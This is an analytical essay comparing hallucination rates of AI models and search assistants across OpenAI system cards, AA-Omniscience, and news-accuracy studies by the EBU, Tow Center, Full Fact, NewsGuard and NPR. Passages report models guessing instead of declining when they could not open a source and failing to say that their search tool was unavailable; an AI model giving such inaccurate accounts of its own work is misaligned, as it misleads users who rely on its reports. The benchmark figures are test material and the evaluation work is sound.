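The study is correlational, as its researchers stress. Users also preferred longer answers ($\beta = 0.334$), which have room for more links, so some of the apparent preference for citations may reflect a preference for detail. Voting for an answer as the better one also isn't quite the same as trusting it. An experiment that added irrelevant links to otherwise identical answers would be far more convincing.

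The votes don't show how often people open the links. Liu and colleagues suspected that many users wouldn't, because the answers sound helpful and confident, but they didn't measure this. Their judges took four minutes per answer, which gives some idea of the effort checking requires, and few people would take that long over a passing question.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors said they looked at the references to reassure themselves about an answer. One said they used Perplexity because it gives its sources, "and then I can check which sources it uses". Checking which sources an assistant used can expose an unreliable website, but the doctor would have to read the page to find out whether it contains the statement.

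## The same questions with browsing on and off, from LongFact to the newest models

In August 2025, OpenAI published a test in which it gave five of its own models the same requests for long answers, with and without a browsing tool, and measured how many of their claims were wrong. This is a cleaner way to measure the effect of search than a citation audit, which doesn't show what the same model would have written without searching. It is also cleaner than comparing ChatGPT's biographies with Perplexity AI's, since the two products may have run on different models.

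### The prompts and the judge

OpenAI took the biography requests from FActScore and the other requests from LongFact, both public collections. The LongFact questions, written by a language model, ask for a detailed account of a specific object, such as a person or place, or of a broad concept. Wei and colleagues released LongFact in 2024 with an automatic judge, SAFE, and a score, F1@K, that rewards both precision and enough detail. OpenAI used its own judge and reported the claim error rate, which gives no credit for detail.

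The judge was o3, which was also one of the five models in the test. The checking had three steps:

1. o3 listed the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the request. It wrote each one as a sentence that made sense alone, listed repeated claims once and ignored fiction.
2. The claims went into batches of ten.
3. Another copy of o3 received each batch with the original request and answer, searched the web, and marked every claim true, false or unsure.

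OpenAI's instructions to the judge include an example that splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he belongs to the Democratic Party. A long answer could produce as many as 100 claims.

Listing repeated claims once stops a model from padding its answer with rewordings of one fact, though different obvious facts still count.

The judge, o3, was also more lenient than FActScore's fact-checkers. It could search the whole web, while they had only Wikipedia, and the error rate presumably includes only claims that it marked false. An error rate of a few percent on this test is therefore not directly comparable with the 41.7% of ChatGPT's claims that failed the FActScore check.

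Because o3 judged its own answers, it might have repeated a mistake in an answer and then accepted it as the judge. That would make o3 look better than it was, but o3 did badly in the test, so this bias can't explain the lead of the GPT-5 models. A more serious concern is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a particular focus on this type of open-ended factual request. The models may do less well on requests that OpenAI did not have in mind.

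### Where search helped and where it did not

The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong. The "off" figures come from OpenAI's chart for browsing disabled, and the "on" figures come from its chart for browsing enabled, which has no bars for gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 family, or its predecessor, GPT-4o.

| Model | Concepts, off | Concepts, on | Objects, off | Objects, on | Biographies, off | Biographies, on |
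|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 6.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | – | 1.1 | – | 5.6 | – |

(The rows follow the order of the charts' legends. The rows for gpt-5-thinking and o3 also fit OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made "over 5 times fewer" errors than o3 in both settings.)

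Search helped most with biographies. It cut the error rate by about three-quarters for o3 and the three GPT-5 models that had search, and by 86% for o4-mini. In a biography with 35 claims, o3 would make eight or nine errors without search and about two with it. At the same length, gpt-5-thinking would average 1.3 errors per biography without search and about one error in every three biographies with it.

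On broad concepts, search made much less difference. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking fell by less than half a point, gpt-5-thinking-nano's stayed the same and o4-mini's rose by 0.8 points. The rise is small enough that it may be noise, or o4-mini may have written longer or more specific answers after searching.

The likely reason is again how often the facts appear in the training text, since far more documents explain a broad concept than give a minor politician's birthplace. But this can't be the whole explanation, because o3 got 5.9% of its claims about concepts wrong without search, which left plenty of room for improvement, and still got 4.5% wrong with search.

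With browsing on, each model's error rate was fairly similar across the three kinds of request, ranging from 4.5% to 5.7% for o3 and from 0.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Search nearly eliminated the higher error rate on questions about people, but a large gap remained between the two models. The remaining errors seem to depend more on how well a model uses its search results than on the subject of the question.

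Changing the model could matter more than adding search. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% of its biography claims wrong, a lower rate than o3's with browsing. But o3 is a weak baseline for GPT-5. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, got only 5.6% of its biography claims wrong without search. On the LongFact questions, GPT-4o's error rates were a few tenths of a point lower than gpt-5-thinking's, too small a difference to put GPT-4o ahead. Much of the "over 5 times" figure therefore comes from how badly o3 did.

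GPT-4o may have scored well by making fewer or safer claims, but we can't check because the charts don't include the number of claims per answer. The same doubt applies to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had identical error rates to gpt-5-thinking on biographies, although it answered far fewer short factual questions correctly in another OpenAI test. The smaller model probably left out facts it did not know.

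OpenAI's instructions to the judge, o3, support this explanation. For answers written without browsing, OpenAI tells o3 to ignore statements such as "I'm not finding" the topic, even if information about it exists online. OpenAI probably added this rule because its models sometimes write such statements. A biography that opens with one and adds a few safe facts would have a very low claim error rate but would be of little use to the reader.

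### Errors in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also tested four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available. The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's chart, and the last is an estimate based on them.

| Model | Claims with an error (%) | Answers with a major error (%) | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
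| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

This chart includes the number of correct claims, so readers can tell whether a model improved just by writing less. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made half a correct claim fewer per answer and about 0.8 fewer wrong ones, a large drop in errors with little loss of information.

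Shorter answers are a weaker explanation for gpt-5-main's improvement. It made about 16% fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, counting all claims, correct or not. That alone could have lowered the share of answers with a major error by roughly 16%. The actual drop was 44%, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

gpt-5-thinking made about 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, but only about five answers in 100 had a major error, so most of its errors seem to have been minor or to have occurred together in the same answers. The count of major errors depends on what OpenAI's judge classed as minor, and a wrong year might be trivial in a chat about a film but serious in a tax question.

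Even with browsing, these models had higher claim error rates on ordinary prompts than on LongFact and FActScore. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 4.5%, compared with at most 1.0% on the public collections. Part of the gap may come from differences in judging. Real users also ask about things that no page explains clearly, and the model may not have used its browsing tool every time. The 1.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT was wrong in everyday use.

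This judge agreed with human checkers on 75% of the claims. OpenAI attributed the disagreements mostly to errors the human checkers had missed, but it reports no outside review of those cases.

The judge flagged 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If people usually flag fewer, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, the two could disagree on at most 9% of the claims in those answers. The 25% disagreement found in the human check is well above that, so it is not a margin of error for the 4.5%. Most likely, the human checkers received a sample with many more doubtful claims than a typical answer contains. The 75% agreement also applies only to this test, and OpenAI gives no matching figure for o3's verdicts on LongFact and FActScore.

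The differences between models are more reliable than the rates, because the same judge marked all four. An overly strict judge would raise every rate, but gpt-5-thinking would probably still have the lowest. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o in Asai's test of scientific references, which OpenAI did not run. It made about half as many errors, although neither model had internet access.

### Short questions and the choice not to answer

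Each SimpleQA question asks for a single fact, so a model can only answer or abstain, and can't write about something else instead. OpenAI ran the test without web access. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last column.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, of the questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
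| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 | 54 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 74 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that ranking models by accuracy alone is misleading. Its example is o4-mini, which is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives many more wrong answers.

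gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano abstained much more often than GPT-4o, which rarely did, but most of the answers they gave were wrong. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong, the same as GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking-nano got 74% wrong.

Without search, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, but only 3.7% of the claims it made in biographies were wrong. The SimpleQA questions may be harder, but a model writing a biography can also leave facts out. If it omits an obscure person's birthplace, it makes no error about it. It would probably make many more errors if readers asked for such facts directly.

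Search should help a lot with questions of this kind, because a single web page answers many of them. OpenAI notes that some models now score close to 100% on SimpleQA. It doesn't name them or explain how they did it, but they probably searched the web, since OpenAI's own best model scored 55% without searching. Near-perfect scores on SimpleQA are weak evidence of accuracy in long answers, where a model has to find many facts, decide which ones belong and combine them without mixing them up.

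### How OpenAI's measures changed after GPT-5

OpenAI kept publishing hallucination results for its new models, but it changed the prompts and the measures. The table covers five system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and an August 2026 update to ChatGPT.

| Model and date | Prompts | What OpenAI counted | Browsing on and off compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ordinary conversations, LongFact, FActScore, SimpleQA | Wrong claims; answers with a major error | Yes, for LongFact and FActScore |
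| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Ordinary conversations, with five subjects also counted separately | Wrong claims; answers with a major error | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Wrong claims; answers with any error | No |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged conversations | Answers with any error; repeats of the flagged error | No |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes prompts | Wrong claims; answers with any error | No |
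| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged conversations | Answers with any error; repeats of the flagged error | No |

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, no longer includes LongFact, FActScore or SimpleQA. OpenAI reported that with browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking got fewer than 1% of its claims wrong in each of five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events.

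Overall, OpenAI described the model as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, was more positive, reporting that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking when the model could search and had its maximum time to reason. OpenAI added that other models, which can make mistakes themselves, had detected the errors. The two descriptions may refer to different settings, and a 30% reduction can be only a few percentage points if the original rate was low.

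Second-hand reports of the GPT-5.2 figures are hard to reconcile. Aigazine, a news site, reports errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of answers. For GPT-5's reasoning model it gives 1.1% and 7.3%, though OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for that model four months earlier, in August. If Aigazine read the charts correctly, the claim rate fell by three-quarters while the answer rate rose by half, so something other than the model must have changed, most likely the prompts or the judge. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), a blog post, quotes a much higher rate of 10.9% from Mashable, and a lower one with browsing, but doesn't specify whether they refer to claims or answers. None of these figures is directly comparable with the August ones.

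For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched to testing on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

An invented example shows how many more claims that might take. Suppose the older model makes 10 claims per answer, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 65% of its answers then contain an error. If the newer model cuts the chance per claim by 23%, to 7.7%, but makes about 12.5 claims per answer, 63% of its answers contain an error, which is 3% below the old rate. So making a quarter more claims could cancel out nearly all the reduction in answers with errors, although the reader would get more correct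 information.

Flagged conversations help show whether a known problem persists, but they are a biased sample. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that testing on an older model's failures should give any new model a small advantage. Errors are partly due to chance, so even the old model would not repeat all of them if it answered the same questions again. OpenAI does warn that these cases don't represent ordinary use.

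In a separate test in the GPT-5.5 system card, which used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI instead found more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 Thinking. It suspected false alarms, because its software removes personal details from conversations before the test, which may make a correct answer look invented. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had not yet confirmed it.

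In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for an error, and repeated the flagged error much less often. Repeats tend to fall more than total errors because a model can avoid the flagged error and make a different one.

A month later, OpenAI reported a much bigger improvement for a new version of Sol in ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets of prompts, including difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes questions and about 30% on the others. The comparison was with GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick model that ChatGPT had been using, so the 60% reduction isn't directly comparable with the "slightly fewer" errors reported in July. OpenAI also cautions that the rates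 come from prompts likely to cause hallucinations and do not reflect ordinary use.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again used only flagged conversations and stopped reporting a claim error rate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models had little time to reason. Without a claim count, readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate claims and how much from fewer claims.

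Astra was also better at admitting that it had not searched. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra. This continues the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking in the earlier tests with broken browsing tools, although the tasks differed.

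OpenAI has good reason to replace its tests, because gpt-5-thinking with browsing on had an error rate of 1.0% or less on LongFact and FActScore. That leaves little room to measure further progress, especially with an imperfect judge. But OpenAI could have kept running the old tests alongside the new ones. Because it did not, readers can't tell from its figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra how much search still helps with a biography, and the August 2025 results remain the most detailed comparison of browsing on and off.

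Anthropic has also made its test of questions with false premises harder, so the new scores cannot be compared with those in earlier system cards, according to hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. On the harder test, Mythos Preview rejected the false premise in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

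The same summary reports that on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and 55.2% with "unsure", which leaves about a third correct. Like gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, it kept its errors down by abstaining on more than half the questions.

### An independent test of 2026 models

The most useful closed-book comparison from outside the model developers is by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions based on authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering.

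Let $c$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and $w$ the share that it answers wrongly. The test's main score is

$$\text{net score} = 100\,(c-w).$$

Scores range from $-100$, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is correct. Abstaining doesn't change the score, so a model gains nothing by guessing when the guess is more likely wrong than right.

The test also has a "hallucination rate", with an unusual definition:

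$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{1-c}.$$

This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. It measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. Based on their SimpleQA results, the rate would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. It would be 89% for gpt-5-thinking, although that model had by far the most right answers of the three. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong.

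When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Grok 4 had the most correct answers, and Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, and only four of 40 models scored above zero. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

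By the following April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, according to Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The top score rose from 13 to 54 in about a year, and the actual improvement is probably larger because most models score lower on the revised questions.

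People often worry that developers train their models on the questions in public tests. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing models' scores on its published questions with their scores on its private ones. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, so training on the published questions does not seem to have raised the scores.

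In the published figures, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and about 10% partially or not at all. Its hallucination rate was therefore around 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which means it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini had either learned fewer of the answers or withheld more of them, but it made less than a quarter as many errors as Claude.

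A person who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1 because it would supply more correct ones, but someone who doesn't check would be better off with Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it was not among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

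## Questions about the news put to search assistants

No model can have learned this morning's news in training, so an assistant has to look it up. News is therefore a stricter test of search than biographies, where a model that finds nothing useful can fall back on what it already knows. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an association of public broadcasters, quotes a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of people who follow news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for it.

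### Finding the article behind an excerpt

In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight search tools in Columbia Journalism Review. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok-2 and a beta version of Grok-3. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 responses were wrong.

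The task should have been easy, because the researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article among the first three results when pasted into an ordinary Google search.

The most likely weak point is the search query. An assistant usually writes its own, and if it turns an excerpt about a court ruling into a search for the ruling, it will find many articles on the same story from other outlets. Pasting the excerpt's exact words into a search engine avoids this. This explanation is a guess, but it would explain how an assistant with a search engine could do worse than the search engine alone.

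Some tools also cited syndicated or copied versions of an article. A syndicated copy has the same words as the original, so it supports whatever the assistant took from it. But the answer credits the wrong publisher, which is a reference failure.

Some of the 20 publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. Blocking may account for part of the 60%, but it doesn't excuse the wrong answers. A tool that couldn't open an article should have said that it couldn't identify it, but the tools seldom declined and guessed instead. Several tools seemed to ignore the blocks, though the evidence for this is less direct, since a tool could also have recognised a blocked article from a copy on another site. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

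Paid tools gave a larger number of confident wrong answers than their free counterparts. This may be because they declined to answer less often, which would produce more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

The 60% error rate is for tracing a pasted paragraph to its source, which few people ask a chatbot to do. A tool could fail this test and still summarise the day's events correctly, so the figure doesn't measure how often these tools got the news wrong. But search assistants name publishers in many of their answers about the news, and an assistant that can't trace a paragraph to its publisher is unreliable about who reported what.

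### Answers graded by journalists

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with more ordinary questions. In December 2024, 45 of its journalists graded the assistants' answers to 100 questions about current events and found significant issues in 51% of those answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*.

In October 2025, the EBU and the BBC published a much larger study of the same four assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The criteria included accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

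| Problem | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81 |
| At least one significant issue | 45 |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31 |
| Major accuracy problem | 20 |

The 45% includes answers whose significant issue was not accuracy. A major accuracy problem appeared in 20% of all answers, and the other 25% had only other significant issues, such as a missing or misleading attribution. The shares with sourcing problems and accuracy problems add up to 51%, six points more than 45%, so at least 6% of answers had both.

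Gemini raised the averages. The EBU reported that Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers and a significant sourcing issue in 72%, while the other assistants were all below 25% for sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant issues, compared with 45% for all four, and about 17% for sourcing.

An answer can fail on both sourcing and accuracy even when the search finds the right page. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* describes an answer about American tariffs in which Gemini relied on the right White House document but misinterpreted it. The document was clear that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl smuggling and did not apply to items related to fentanyl.

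Among answers with direct quotations, 12% of the quotations were inaccurate, including some that the assistants had invented. Perplexity AI had made the opposite mistake in 2023, when it copied a journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman but left out the quotation marks.

Some answers presented satire or opinion as fact, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An assistant may have only a passage of text written to look like news, without the masthead and other headlines that help readers of a satirical site recognize the joke.

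The EBU compared the new results with the earlier BBC study and found some improvement. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the new study, since the figure for the whole study was 45%. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions and accuracy problems in 29%. Its 53% is 16 points above the BBC's figure for the same four assistants, a larger gap than the 14-point improvement. The two broadcasters used different questions and languages, and some journalists may have graded more strictly than others. Comparing the BBC's results with its own earlier ones avoids some of these differences, so the improvement is believable, though its size is uncertain.

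The graders also had an interest in the result, because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for the same audience. They may be quicker than other readers to call a vague attribution a serious problem. This possible bias is less of a concern for accuracy, because anyone can check whether a date or a quotation is right.

### Election questions in 2026

The Tow Center's 60% and the EBU's 45% describe products from 2025. OpenAI alone has since replaced its models several times, so neither figure measures how current search assistants perform. Tests from 2026 still found many factual errors, at least on elections.

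Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Grok's rate was nearly 52%. If the four answered equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 31%.

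Forum AI also announced that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That figure is much less useful because it combines errors such as a wrong polling date with debatable choices of newspaper. For foreign policy questions, 35% of responses cited state-controlled media such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. Some of those citations may have been reasonable, for instance in an answer about what the Chinese government claims.

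Forum AI reported, as one of its sharpest findings, that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Length could explain some of this, since a polished answer with many citations probably makes more claims than a short one.

Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts on foreign affairs. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, argues that the model companies are "essentially grading their own homework". That is a good reason for outside tests, but it isn't evidence that Forum AI's model grades accurately. Anthropic replied that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

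The British think tank Demos found a similar figure, with factual errors in 34.1% of chatbot responses about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The errors included a wrong election date, wrong information about voter ID, a candidate who did not exist, and two invented scandals, one about expenses and one about nepotism. Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika. Replika may have raised the average, since it is a companion app that people don't normally use to look up election rules. The two studies used different questions, countries and systems, so their similar results are probably a coincidence.

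### The same 22 questions every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July 2026. It repeated the questions because asking each one only once can't detect an assistant that answers correctly one day and wrongly the next. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers graded the responses for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

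The results, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, were mixed. On many questions the models gave reliable, accurate answers, and none repeated the central falsehoods attached to the more sensitive subjects. The weaknesses were mostly of other kinds. Models gave old figures as current ones, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The Turkish news site TRT Haber describes four of the cases:

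| Question | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small-boat arrivals in Britain, first half of 2026 | 12,210 | 11,884 |
| Weekly payment to asylum seekers | £8.86 | £9.95 where meals are provided |
| Britain's prime minister on September 15, 2026 | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| England's last major football trophy | 2022 | 2025 |

Some of the answers suggest whether the models were searching. On August 4, Gemini gave the small-boats figure using a total that ran to August 1, which it must have looked up because it can't have learned it in training. DeepSeek named Starmer as prime minister two months after Burnham had taken over. Almost any recent page about the British government would have corrected it, so DeepSeek probably answered from memory or retrieved something very old. Full Fact's results therefore seem to mix search-grounded and closed-book errors, so they don't test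 search alone.

Gemini's small-boats error is the more instructive one, because each step looks sound. Gemini took the total for the year so far and subtracted the arrivals in July:

$$14{,}526 - 2{,}316 = 12{,}210.$$

Both numbers and the subtraction are correct. But the first number ran to August 1 and the second stopped at July 31, so the result covers January to June plus August 1. Herbert (2026), in *Small boat crossings plummet in first half of 2026*, reported on July 2 that the Home Office figure for January to June was 11,884. Gemini's answer was 326 too high, or just under 3%. If the Home Office made no later revisions, 326 people arrived on August 1.

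A citation audit could easily miss this error, because both inputs have a source and the answer is close enough to the correct figure to look right. Gemini did not need to calculate anything, since the correct figure had been public for a month. Most of the other answers to this question were correct.

The errors about the asylum payment have a simpler explanation. The rate for people in accommodation with meals rose from £8.86 to £9.95 in June 2025, and both Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the old rate. They could have taken it from outdated training data or from an outdated official page. In *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure*, Asl (2026) reported for Full Fact in September that Stirling Council's website still showed £8.86 long after the change. No evidence links the chatbots' answers to that page, but a reader who saw the council's name beside the figure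 would have had good reason to believe it.

Outdated answers are a long-standing problem. In the BBC's first study, assistants described former leaders as still in office, and Copilot relied on out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence, according to the technology site DIGIT. Pages that were correct when written stay online after they become outdated, often without a warning, and may have collected more links than newer pages.

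On the football question, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. England's women won the European Championship in both years. The change could have come from a different search result, the random choice of tokens, or the model not searching at all. In an audit that asks 22 questions once each, one such change would move a model's score by 4.5 percentage points.

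Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is that answers sound equally confident whether they are right or outdated. He wants AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. That would help with the questions about the prime minister and football, but not with the one about small boats, where Gemini had recent figures but combined them wrongly. OpenAI replied that factual accuracy was a main focus and that its newer models continued to reduce errors.

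### False stories and planted pages

Full Fact had earlier asked models a harder kind of question, about fake content and false claims circulating online. It counted 39 major errors in five months, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels (Full Fact, 2026). In some cases the models linked to fake news sites. Full Fact used the models' APIs, which may behave differently from the apps most people use.

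Some of the false answers came after Full Fact had published an article correcting the claim, so the model had either not found the correction or not used it. GPT-4o and GPT-5 usually cited fact-checkers in the test by Vykopal and colleagues, but a recent correction may be harder to find, because search engines have had less time to index it and other sites less time to repeat it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. In its 2025 audit, about one in three answers was false. Copilot, Perplexity, Claude, Meta AI, Mistral's chatbot and Inflection's Pi all repeated one false claim as fact, and several cited the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, according to Euronews (2025).

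Search can make this kind of error more likely. People who invent a news story often write the first pages about it, and reliable outlets may never mention it, so a search for the story returns mostly planted text. The assistant may summarise that text faithfully and attach a working link to it, so the citation would pass an audit of whether cited pages support the assistant's claims.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The drop from a third is weak evidence of progress, because that round used only ten claims. A single claim could move the overall rate by as much as ten points, depending on how many chatbots repeated it. The rate is also a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions, since NewsGuard chose the claims because they were false and spreading.

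### Chatbots, AI Overviews and ordinary search

Nearly all these tests lack a baseline, which makes an error rate of 20% or 30% hard to judge. People who look things up for themselves also click on outdated pages and believe false stories. The Tow Center used Google as a reference point, but only for finding excerpts.

NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions in English based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to popular chatbots, the largest search engines, and the AI summaries that appear above search results. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise, and so did Google's AI Overview.

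In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". No students took the test, so the comparison is his judgement.

NPR compared the chatbots with search engines by counting outright failures. An AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, while a page of search results failed only if its relevant links contained only false information. This rule favours search engines, because a page with one sound article among several false ones passes, even though a reader might click on a false one. The chatbots still failed less often, which makes the result more convincing.

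The AI summaries did worse than both. They debunked most of the false stories, but failed more often than the ordinary links beneath them. Part of that difference may come from the generous rule for links. The summaries also varied a great deal:

| Summary | How often it appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overview | 27 of 30 questions | Debunked the story most of the time |
| DuckDuckGo | Between Google and Bing | Between Google and Bing |
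| Microsoft's Bing | Fewer than half of the questions | Failed to debunk it most of the time |

Bing's poor result rests on at most 14 summaries. Google's result matters more because AI Overviews reach more people. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion users a month, and users can't turn the overviews off. Thirty questions about foreign propaganda can't show how accurate AI Overviews are on other news. Outside the news, the British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools, including AI Overviews, on 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its *Can you trust AI?* reports that the tools often misread information and sometimes gave risky advice.

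NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Forum AI's figure of 35% for foreign policy answers seems less damning given that result, though the two tests used different questions. ChatGPT sometimes used such sources critically. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

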